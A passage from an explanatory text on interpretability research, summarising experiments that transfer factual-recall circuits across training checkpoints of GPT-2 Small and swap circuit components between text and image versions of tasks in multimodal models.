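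Another experiment by Ou and colleagues shows that edge sets for factual recall are not always interchangeable. They took circuits from different stages of training and ran the circuits' edges in later versions of GPT-2 Small. Edge sets from after an early turning point performed 54% better on average than those from before it. But the earlier sets came from a model that was still learning the facts, so they may have been incomplete circuits rather than working alternatives.

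Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, swapped parts of circuits between the text and image versions of five tasks, in three models that accept both. One task was recalling a fact about a person or landmark that the prompt either named or showed. The researchers divided each circuit into the components that process the name or image, those that process the question, and those at the final position. Averaged over tasks and models, the text and image circuits shared only 12% of the question components and 38% of the final-position components, after a correction for chance. Yet swapping either of these parts hardly affected faithfulness. Swapping the components that process the name or image lowered faithfulness to the level of random components.

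Low overlap therefore had different explanations in different parts of the same circuit. The failure at the name or image is partly due to the method. Image patches have no exact counterparts among the tokens of a name, so Nikankin and colleagues had to ignore position when they swapped those components. Two phrasings of a question about France would be easier to align. Swapping the components separately at "France", the relation tokens and the final position would show which step of recall, if any, depends on the wording.
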